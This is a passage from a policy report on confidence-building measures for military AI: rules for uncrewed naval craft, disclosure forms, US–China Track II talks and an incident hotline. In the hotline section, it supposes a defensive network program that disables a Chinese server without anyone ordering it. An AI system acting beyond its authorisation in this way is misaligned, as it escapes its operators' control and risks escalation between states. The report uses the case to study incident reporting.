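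In the second case, in December 2016, sailors from a Chinese navy ship lifted a US underwater drone out of the sea off the Philippines while the American survey ship *Bowditch* was nearby to recover it. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship left with it. China's defence ministry said the sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the drone five days after the seizure.

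The 2014 memorandum tells each side not to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, which sounds like a ban on what the Chinese sailors did. But the memorandum defines a military vessel partly through Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, and that article describes a ship with a commanding officer and a disciplined crew. The drone had neither. (The 1972 agreement would not have been much better under water. The United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, as the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes.)

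In both cases people interfered, apparently on purpose, with a drone that was behaving normally, so these incidents are poor examples of software confusing an adversary. But they show that the gap in the rules matters even for simple machines.

### What CNAS proposed

In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine captain, proposes three steps to close the gap. He builds on existing rules because navies already accept them.

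The United States would first declare, preferably with allies such as Japan and Australia, that it will apply the existing codes to uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China that say so explicitly. A later, fuller agreement would set radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach uncrewed ones, commit both sides not to blind uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or jam their control links, and ban nuclear weapons on them. Shugart also wants a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue", and areas where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time.

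His measures cover all uncrewed craft, including remotely piloted ones. Outsiders cannot see whether a craft is autonomous, so a rule that applied only to autonomous craft would invite repeated accusations. CNAS recommends limiting the rules to things a rival can observe, such as position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts, and leaving out how the software would respond to an attack.

Horowitz's 2026 proposal for an "autonomous incidents agreement", an idea he and Scharre suggested in 2021, would create a forum for sharing information about deployed military systems that use machine learning. It is mainly meant to make an innocent explanation believable after an incident. The US–China channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 could carry such explanations. But Horowitz's agreement depends on a government volunteering that its system has failed, whereas most of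 Shugart's rules would let the other side see a violation for itself.

The two approaches would work well together. Shugart's rules would apply during the encounter, and Horowitz's forum would help afterwards.

### The exercise

CNAS tested its ideas at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, had given the project $100,000 and helped raise another $100,000 for the workshop. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the scenario, which was set in 2030. In it, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands, the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both had filled the area with uncrewed craft. The participants were split into groups, and each was told to assume that a different set of confidence-building measures had been in place before the crisis. This let the organisers compare how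 each group thought the crisis would unfold.

Shugart concluded that the measures might not work in a full crisis, because either side might set them aside. Governments might want to use drones more freely then, since they can shoot one down to show resolve without killing anyone. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation.

According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants still thought it worthwhile for the United States and its allies to adopt the rules alone. Accidents could still happen if only one side were careful, but they would be less likely than if both were reckless.

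This evidence is thin because one workshop with a few groups can show how a rule might fail, but not how often. Founders Pledge lists American officials, officers, diplomats and staff of AI companies among the participants and mentions nobody from China, so the players presumably had to guess how Beijing would react.

Such agreements have a mixed record in real crises. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States and the Soviet Union together had nearly 150 warships in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Agreements between India and China to limit forces along their border did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and CNAS suggests the agreements may have kept the death toll down.

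### One night in the strait

In the earlier example, a frigate's captain sees a rival's uncrewed boat turn towards him and ignore his radio calls. Suppose both navies have adopted Shugart's measures, including notice of exercises as in the 1972 agreement.

The captain already knows that the other navy is training nearby. The boat's lights mark it as uncrewed, and he can compare the position it broadcasts with his own radar. It is approaching from his left, so the ordinary collision regulations require it to give way, but it doesn't.

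He calls again, this time on the frequency reserved for uncrewed craft, and reaches an operator ashore. She tells him that she has lost the link and that the boat is out of control. The frigate turns away and speeds up.

The captain might jam the boat, but that could cut off the operator just as she is trying to regain control. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. If one side reports interference with its command networks and the other side finds that it is the cause, the other side must quickly stop the interference, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The operator could make a similar report if the frigate's equipment had caused the fault.

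Her message is the weakest part of the procedure, because a navy planning an attack could send it too. The captain should treat the message as a reason to wait if he has room to turn, but he keeps the right to defend his ship. In an area where both sides have promised to stay unarmed, he can look for a missile launcher, but he can't see explosives inside the hull.

An automatic warning would help if nobody ashore has noticed the fault. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other, and an uncrewed boat could switch these on when it loses its link. This would not work for every failure, because a boat that has mistaken a frigate for a buoy will still show its normal lights.

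The next morning the frigate's navy sends its radar record to the other side's attaché, and at the yearly review it can ask whether the fault has been fixed. A Soviet admiral could promise to punish one pilot, but a navy that corrects its software can change the behaviour of every boat it owns. The frigate's navy can check the correction only by watching how the boats behave afterwards.

### Would governments want the rules?

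The 1972 agreement protected sailors and pilots on both sides, and each navy had an interest in keeping its own people alive. Drones weaken that interest, because ramming one mostly costs its owner money, while ramming a crewed ship may kill people and start a war. CNAS adds that a rival might harass a drone to learn how its software or distant operator reacts.

Some governments may therefore prefer to leave drones unprotected. If states can express their anger by attacking machines rather than people, they may find it easier to back down. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But he had come close to ordering the strike, so leaving drones open to attack is a rather unreliable way to prevent escalation.

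Geography is a harder problem, because the 1972 rules apply only on the high seas. In early 1988 two US warships sailed close to the Crimean coast to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. The two countries settled that dispute in 1989, when the Soviet Union acknowledged the right and the United States quietly stopped asserting it there. McKinney thinks a similar bargain might work in the South China Sea. Without one, an American drone and a Chinese frigate will often meet in water where the two governments disagree about whether the drone should be there.

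If Redden and Saunders are right, China uses the risk of a collision to discourage American patrols, so it may not want safer encounters. A rule protecting uncrewed boats would make those patrols safer as well as cheaper. Accepting the rule might also look like accepting the patrols.

American opponents have worried about status instead. Pedrozo argued in 2012 that an incidents-at-sea agreement would treat China's navy as an equal, which he thought it was not. He counted 11 American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones, a comparison now badly out of date. He also objected that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the fishing boats and civilian agencies responsible for much of the harassment, and this objection holds up better. Uncrewed boats make the gap worse because an observer may be unable to tell who owns one. The US Navy has used boats run by a private company, Saildrone, in the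 Persian Gulf.

A unilateral declaration avoids most of these obstacles, and Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by making one, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. The declaration would make only American boats more predictable, so it would help Chinese captains but not American ones. Shugart also concedes that China might be suspicious of rules that the United States wrote first.

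China's interests could still change. Redden and Saunders expected in 2012 that China might become more willing to accept mutual restraint within 10 to 15 years, as its navy operated further from home. The more drones China sends into waters where other navies can seize them, the more it would gain from a rule against seizing them.

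## What can states disclose about doctrine and testing?

Rules for encounters work because each navy can see what the other's boats do. But neither can see how the other tested a boat's software, who approved it or what would make the other withdraw it. A navy can learn these things only through spying or if the other government discloses them.

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued for borrowing such disclosures from the Cold War. They reasoned that nobody can be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until armies have fought with it, and that rivals who talk may learn sooner. But they thought the old measures would probably fail unless governments adapted them to present conditions. A few months later, Horowitz and Scharre's paper for CNAS listed specific measures and the drawbacks of each.

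UNIDIR ran a project on the same question from 2022 to 2024. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) planned to map the risks of military AI and then look for measures that states might accept. In May 2024 UNIDIR showed ten kinds of measure to delegates from all the UN's regional groups, who scored them from 1 to 4 for acceptability and for likely impact. Puscas gives the averages in the project's final report, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, and cautions that a larger group might have answered differently.

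### What a rival learns

Publishing doctrine reveals the least to rivals, who learn which uses of AI a military allows and who is responsible for them, but almost nothing about any one system. Delegates rated national AI strategies the most acceptable measure on the list, at 3.7, but rated their impact lower, at 3.3. The main risk is embarrassment. CNAS warns that a government whose conduct plainly contradicts its principles can discredit the principles as well as itself. Publishing doctrine also helps at home, because officials who want more careful testing can cite it.

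Officers can learn more by questioning each other in private, where they have less need to look tough. One navy might ask what the other's boats do when they lose their radio link near a frigate. Delegates scored regular talks of this kind highly for both acceptability (3.4) and impact (3.5). But a frank answer could help an enemy in war. For example, learning that the boats turn for home without a link would give the enemy a good reason to jam them.

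When a state explains how its lawyers review new weapons, a rival learns when the reviews happen, whom the lawyers consult and perhaps whether a software update triggers another review. The United States urges other countries to conduct strict reviews but does not share its reviews of specific weapons, according to CNAS. A government with a sound procedure risks little by describing it, but critics will notice if the procedure is cursory or a weapon skipped it. That may be why delegates rated publishing an outline only 3.0 for acceptability, compared with 3.3 for paying to train other countries' reviewers.

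CNAS suggests treating testing the same way, so that a military would publish the steps a system must pass but keep the technical details secret. A rival could then learn whether the other side tests its boats in heavy traffic or under jamming, and whether it repeats the tests after an update. Sharing good testing practice scored 3.5 for acceptability. The risk is that a rival who adopts better methods gets weapons that work better in a war. CNAS leaves open whether an enemy's reliable system is more dangerous than an unreliable one. For two navies that share a strait in peacetime, the unreliable system is probably more dangerous.

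In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and two colleagues (2024) propose that states also share some findings from evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make it do harm. (Two of the four worked at OpenAI, whose models such tests examine.) They argue that sharing these findings would show how a model behaves with less risk of revealing how its makers built it. This works better for a language model than for a weapon, because a weapon's behaviour is often what an enemy wants to know. They would begin with the states that endorsed the Political Declaration, which would make the exchange easier but leave out China and Russia.

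A state that gives advance notice of an exercise tells its rivals when and where its uncrewed boats will train. The notice contains nothing about the boats' software, but it gives a rival time to send a ship with sensors to observe them directly.

Invited observers can see whether operators step in when they should. They can also ask to see a boat stop on command, time its reactions and note what confuses it. The host will choose a calm day and a well-rehearsed crew, so a good demonstration is weaker evidence than a bad one. The REAIM Pathways encourage such visits, and also joint table-top exercises, which reveal less because officers play through a crisis on paper.

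Reports of failures reveal the most, since an enemy could try to recreate the conditions in which a system failed. They may also be the most useful disclosure in a crisis. Shoker and colleagues point out that a government is more likely to be believed when it blames an accident on a flaw it has already disclosed. A government could disclose an imaginary flaw to have an excuse ready, but this would make its own system look unreliable. Delegates at UNIDIR's workshop suggested reporting incidents or signalling when a system behaves unexpectedly, and the incidents agreement Horowitz proposed in 2026 would give states a forum for this. The register of failures in the US Senate's draft law would be a domestic record, but a military has to keep such a record before it can share any of it.

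### Fifty years of exercise notices

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. Darilek (1998) writes that neutral and non-aligned states pushed for these measures and that the superpowers did not really welcome them.

American officials soon looked for a way around the promise. Declassified cables described in Unredacted's *Tanks participating in the Reforger 83 "military movement"* (2014) show advisers at the State and Defense Departments proposing to call Reforger, a large exercise, a "military movement" instead of a manoeuvre. The Helsinki text also mentioned major movements but did not define them. A navy could evade a rule about exercises with "autonomous" boats in the same way, by calling the exercise a technical trial or saying that people ashore were steering.

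The measures became stronger over time. In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep in its own territory for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. From 1987 states had a right to send observers to each other's large exercises. The Vienna Document followed in 1990 and now applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They exchange data each year on their forces, main weapons, budgets and planned exercises, and can check the data on site, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). From 1992 to 2012 they carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*.

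This system could not stop a government that had decided to go to war. The news site Mamul.am reports that Russia ignored a Ukrainian request in 2021 to explain its military activity near the border, and that it stopped accepting inspectors in early 2022, citing the pandemic. Ukraine called an emergency meeting for 15 February 2022, and Russia invaded nine days later. The refusals had some value as a warning, because Russia had accepted a duty to answer and other states could see that it was refusing to do so.

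Much of the exchange continued without Russia. Fifty states had submitted their data by February 2023, four of them late. Russia has since complained to the OSCE that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refuse to invite its observers, and it admits taking "countermeasures". This is only Russia's account, but it suggests that states now withhold invitations to show displeasure.

Shoker and colleagues note that a narrower exchange continued during Russia's war in Ukraine, with Russia still notifying the United States of missile launches through centres set up in the Cold War to reduce nuclear risk. Neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. Governments might keep reporting stray uncrewed boats for the same reason, even after they stop inviting each other's observers.

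### The biological weapons forms

The yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention are a closer model for AI testing, because they describe work that outsiders cannot easily see. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information instead. They are now due to submit six forms by 15 April each year, on subjects such as laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes.

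Fewer than half of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed their confidence-building forms in any year before 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*. A record 113 filed in 2024, about 60 per cent. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). Training by the unit, which collects the forms, probably helped. It held 55 training events between 2022 and August 2025, and the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. The unit's head, Daniel Feakes, gave these figures at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

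Participation is better than the quality of the answers. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and many worried that information was wrong or missing. Some suspected certain governments of leaving things out deliberately. Other errors were honest, for example where officials understood "biodefence" differently. Nobody is formally responsible for reviewing the forms or asking governments to explain gaps. A state can also tick a box marked "nothing new to declare".

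Few officials regularly read the forms either. In a poll of about 60 officials who handle the convention for their governments, taken at a workshop in late 2024, only 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' forms, and 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. Outside experts can't review most of the forms in their place, because 65 per cent of those filed by August 2025 were open only to other members. Governments have been discussing improvements in a working group since 2023, but its report was still a draft in late August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

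Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that filling in the forms had taught them what their own country's laboratories were doing. Filling in a form on AI testing might likewise show a defence ministry gaps in its own oversight, such as those GAO found at the Pentagon.

### A form for an autonomous boat

The form below is an illustration, not a document that any state uses. In it, an imaginary navy describes the uncrewed patrol boats it keeps in the strait.

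| Question | What the navy discloses | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do by itself? | It steers and avoids other ships. A person ashore controls the gun. | Range, sensors and weapon performance |
| Who approves it? | The chief engineer, a legal adviser and the deputy minister, before development and again before deployment | Their reasons and the legal opinion |
| How does the navy test it? | Simulation, harbour trials, sea trials in traffic, trials under jamming | Test data, scenarios and scores |
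| How does it train operators? | A four-week course, with practice in spotting the software's mistakes | Individual results and tactics |
| What happens if the link fails? | The boat stops and shows two red lights. | How much interference breaks the link |
| What leads to a new test? | Any change to the steering or gun software | The code and the list of changes |
| What leads to withdrawal? | A failure to stop on command, or repeated unexplained turns towards other ships | The number of failures allowed |
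| What went wrong last year? | One boat failed to give way. The navy withdrew the type for six weeks and corrected the software. | The exact conditions that caused the fault |

The question about operators is included because Horowitz expects psychology and organisational behaviour to shape how people use AI more than the technology does. The navy withholds the number of failures that would lead to the whole fleet being withdrawn, because a rival who knew the number might provoke that many.

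Puscas reproduces a useful test for a disclosure form from a 2013 UN expert report on outer space. For each measure, states should ask who could confirm that it had happened, and how. A statement that an uncrewed boat stops when it loses its link is easy to confirm, because any nearby ship can see whether it does. Observers could attend a sea trial. The approval chain is harder to confirm, because a foreign reader could compare it with published regulations but could not tell whether the deputy minister in the chain had read the file.

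Someone would also need to read the completed forms. An annual meeting at which states question each other about their answers would help, and 77 per cent of the officials polled about the biological forms saw value in discussing them together. A large new body seems unnecessary, since the biological weapons unit has an authorised staff of four. It also seems unpopular, since UNIDIR's delegates gave a new UN expert group on confidence-building for AI only 2.5 for acceptability, the lowest score on the list.

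### False answers

A government could lie on this form, or describe a harmless system in detail and leave out a worse one. The 2022 UNIDIR paper lists selective implementation and deception as common problems with confidence-building measures, and Feakes told the convention's members that their forms were no substitute for verification. An AI form would be weaker than the biological forms in one respect, because those support a legal ban, while a false answer about testing an uncrewed boat would break only a political promise.

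A false disclosure does more harm the more its reader relies on it. CNAS warns that a state might cut back its own military AI because it trusted a rival that was cheating. A ship's captain who has read a disclosure form still has his radar and guns, so he loses little if the form is false, unless it persuades him to wait too long.

Specific answers are also harder to fake than general ones. It is almost impossible to catch a navy breaking a promise of "rigorous testing", but if it has written that its boats stop when they lose their link, a single boat that keeps going will make it look dishonest or incompetent. Auditors and reporters provide some further evidence, though more about some countries than others. A Chinese officer can read in GAO's reports how few of its Responsible AI posts the Pentagon had filled, while an American officer can find much less of this kind of information about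 the Chinese forces. The same answer therefore deserves more trust when it comes from some governments than when it comes from others.

So far, states have mainly disclosed policy, such as the American directive, India's framework and China's position papers. The Pentagon went a little further in March 2024, when it showed its Responsible AI Toolkit to delegates at the meeting on the Political Declaration. Information about failures has come out in a much less orderly way. The public learned of the chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship only because anonymous sources talked to CNN, and the Chinese government may have found out the same way.

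## What have unofficial talks between rivals contributed?

Diplomats call unofficial talks between rivals Track II, and talks between governments Track I. Track II participants are mostly academics, retired officers and former officials, sometimes joined by technology company staff, and they cannot commit their countries to anything. A government may let former officials discuss in private how its weapons fail, even if it would never tell a rival this itself.

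Rivals have long used unofficial talks to discuss nuclear weapons. Soviet and Western scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and retired Indian and Pakistani officers and officials meet in the Ottawa Dialogue. The best-documented talks on military AI are between Americans and Chinese. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run them since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

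### Memos, dinners and deniability

At a public event transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants described how the dialogue works. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, funds the dialogue. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, leads the American team. More than 20 Chinese experts contribute, though not all attend every round.

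The teams published nothing for the first few years, so participants did not have to speak with audiences at home in mind. They met in third countries, with time for dinners and side conversations, and moved online during the pandemic. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood a subject. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks the most valuable memos were about the ways AI fails. If American officials believe that China does not understand those failures, they may expect it to rush untested systems into service, and decide to rush as well. An accurate Chinese memo weakens that argument only somewhat, because a procurement officer may ignore a problem that a professor at Tsinghua understands.

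In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks, gives two reasons why governments tolerate them. Officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question. They also keep "total deniability", so they can adopt an idea that works and disown one that doesn't.

Ideas seem to reach governments mainly through people. Kahl, Edelman and Ryan Hass, another American participant, have all worked in government. CISS does research for China's Foreign Ministry and other ministries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). Both teams also publish some of their work, but outsiders cannot see which papers officials read or how they use them.

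### Two glossaries and some war games

The teams noticed early that they had no common definitions. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, says they were encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

The AI teams have produced a more modest result, a pair of parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) belongs to this pair. The first version came out in August 2024, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) complains that the two sides still have no agreed glossary, and that the American terms leave out "meaningful human control", which the Chinese side has begun to define. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, says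 its purpose was to learn why the two sides define things differently, not just to agree on a definition. Understanding those differences is useful for scholars, but it won't help much in a crisis if both governments have promised "control" and mean different things by it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who also ran the CNAS exercise on uncrewed craft, used scenarios to get participants away from their prepared scripts. She wrote scenarios about accidents that either country could have caused. The subjects included disinformation, AI's connection with nuclear use, and the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. When participants met in person, they played in mixed teams. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side considered most dangerous.

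Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalls that almost everyone stressed keeping humans in the loop. This is weak evidence of what either country would do in a real crisis, because players on mixed teams in a game about avoiding accidents have little reason to take risks.

### From discussion to proposals

Later papers suggest specific measures. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis into four phases: a machine fails or a government takes a risky decision, the machine acts, the action does harm, and the harmed state responds. In a reply, Kahl proposes a joint list of failure types, standard procedures for communicating after an accident, and a pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two forces. If the frigate's captain in the strait believed such a pledge, it would matter to him. Sun Chenghao of CISS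 warns that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval.

In September 2026, about two weeks before President Xi visited Washington, two participants went further in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of meaningful human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

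The label "nuclear-style" overstates the similarity between Sisson's rule and nuclear treaties, which have often relied on counting missiles. Sisson's rule depends on who gave an order, and a country under cyberattack cannot see whether a person or a program started the attack. The rule might still make accidents less likely if each military wrote it into its own procedures. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

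### Chinese and European experts

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, ran a second series of talks, in which Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, decision-support software misidentified civilian vessels. Participants worried about poor training data and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other after such a mistake. Another scenario, about AI-enabled weapons on land, raised the question of who would be accountable for unintended harm.

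The most unusual recommendation in the Tsinghua CISS summary is to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to think. Militaries buy such software partly for its speed, so they would lose some of its benefit. The summary also recommends inviting defence and foreign-policy officials as observers, probably because the experts felt their work was too far from policy.

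### What the governments have said

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides called it constructive, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two governments had expected different conversations. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that no official meeting followed for more than two years.

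The leaders' meetings produced more, but some of the results rest on officials' spoken accounts.

| Meeting | In writing | Officials' spoken accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Each side's own summary of the talks | None needed to understand the outcome |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None needed to understand the outcome |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China's published statement that the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said so first |
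| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Bessent said the aim was more transparency |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None cited in the Reuters report | Bessent said humans should be involved in military decisions |

The clearest written limit on a military use of AI is the Lima statement by Biden and Xi, which affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision but not the software that warns of an attack or suggests a response.

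The Beijing statement had less substance, and China's foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda for the dialogue. By then, little cooperation had followed the Lima statement, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

The United States and China published separate lists of what they had agreed in Washington. The American list, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The terms differ despite seven years of unofficial work on terminology.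 The two lists probably describe the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. But an official could later argue that a faulty patrol boat is not a "super intelligence" incident.

Neither announcement of the channel defines an incident, names the offices at each end or sets a time limit for replying. According to China's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

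Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. This seems right, and it lowers the standard they have to meet. A channel can be worth having even if both countries keep racing to develop military AI, provided that someone uses it when an AI system goes wrong.

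The Shenzhen understanding is the least certain of all. Lawder and Chiacu report for Reuters that Bessent told CNBC humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. A single drone strike is a military decision but may not be a major action. Lawder and Chiacu cite only Bessent's remarks, not a written agreement. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so until one does, it is safer to treat it as one official's description of a conversation.

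### What an incident message would have to say

Jiang suggests that a hotline message could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Those labels would help, but a government planning an attack could also use them.

Suppose an American program that defends military networks traces an intrusion to a server in China and disables it without authorisation. The server happens to support a Chinese early-warning radar. A useful message might read: "At 02:14 GMT one of our defensive programs disabled the server at this address. Nobody ordered it. We cut off the program at 02:31. We do not yet know why it acted, and will report again at 04:00."

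The time and address let Chinese technicians find the event in their own records and check whether the activity really stopped at 02:31. The promise of another report gives their commanders a reason to wait. The Americans can send the message before the investigation ends because it admits what they don't know. A complete explanation sent three days later would be more accurate but probably too late to help.

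The Chinese side might still suspect a trick, because an attacker trying to blind the radar could stop at 02:31 once it had succeeded. The United States would be more convincing if it also did something an attacker would not want to do, such as pulling its aircraft back from the area the radar covers or giving China the information it needs to restore the server. It would also help if the United States had disclosed a flaw in advance.

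The recipients also need to know the message is genuine, since AI can imitate an official's voice or writing. Kahl proposes agreed methods for verifying text and voice, and a promise by both sides never to fake each other's communications.

An honest message would reveal that an American program could reach a Chinese military server, and some governments would rather risk a misunderstanding than admit that. They may also not know what happened. Xiao points to an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. If a company's program caused the damage, the company would have to tell its own government before anyone could tell Beijing.

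### Calls that nobody answers

Even a well-written message is useless if the other side won't take the call. In February 2023, when the United States accused China of flying a spy balloon over its territory, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, blames China's rigid hierarchy. She says junior officers can't take the initiative, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

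If Freeman is right, a new telephone line for AI incidents could go unanswered for the same reason. An incident between automated systems might also leave only minutes to decide. A channel designed for messages that need no reply would therefore be better. A Chinese duty officer who receives a written notice only has to pass it on, which takes less authority than speaking for China. Regular test messages and reports of minor faults would also help, because they would make opening a message routine instead of a political decision.

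Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later. This is sensible, but China has cut military contacts to protest American actions, and no technical design can prevent that.

### Who deserves the credit?

At the Brookings event, Kahl said participants in the dialogue had agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud to see Biden and Xi endorse the principle in Lima. Forrest went further and attributed the agreement to the glossary.

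The dates count against Forrest's claim. The United States had already made this pledge with Britain and France in 2022, two years before the first glossary appeared, so the dialogue can't explain much of the American position. It may have helped on the Chinese side, where officials could have heard from their own scholars that the Americans were serious. But the evidence for this comes mainly from the participants, who have an interest in showing that their work matters.

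The incident channel is a similar case. Jiang's hotline proposal appeared only days before American officials suggested an AI incident-reporting mechanism to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, which left very little time for one paper to change a government's plans. Kahl and others had suggested similar measures earlier, so the dialogue may have helped make the idea familiar. But officials could also have found it in Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 proposal for an incidents agreement for autonomous systems.

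The 2024 Geneva meeting gives sceptics a good argument. By then the unofficial dialogue had been running for more than four years, and one of its main purposes was to prevent misunderstandings. Yet the two governments arrived with different ideas of what they were there to discuss. The people preparing the meeting had either not heard the dialogue's lessons or ignored them.

Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II both inside and outside government. One reason is that the participants have agreed mostly on things neither government opposed, such as not letting a machine start a nuclear war. They have made less progress where an agreement would require concessions. Xiao acknowledged at the Brookings event that tension between the two countries had limited what the dialogue achieved, and that new sanctions made it harder for participants to meet.

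CISS's work for Chinese ministries raises a further doubt, since its scholars may not feel free to depart from official policy. But those ties also make it more likely that someone in the Chinese government hears what the Americans said. The dialogue would be less useful with wholly independent scholars whom the government ignored.

The strongest evidence for the value of Track II talks is that they continued when official talks did not. Between May 2024 and the renewed contacts of 2026, American and Chinese experts kept discussing military AI while their governments held no formal meeting on it. They also wrote down options that officials could use when the politics changed. This was useful and took few resources, but it was far less than bringing about the Lima statement or the incident channel.

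The two sides may be heading for another mismatch over what to discuss. CNAS (2026) regards military AI as the most tractable subject for official talks, because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Sun, writing with Xiao and colleagues, would rather build on existing principles than rush into substantive military talks, and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation over export controls. China may not accept that condition, since those controls are among its main complaints about American AI policy.

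## Can export controls slow the spread of military drones and AI?

A country that makes drones or advanced chips can require a licence for every sale abroad, whether or not its rivals agree. But a buyer it turns away may find another seller, so governments whose companies make similar goods try to coordinate. They do this in informal groups known as multilateral export control regimes, not through the Political Declaration, whose final text omits exports.

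### How a regime works

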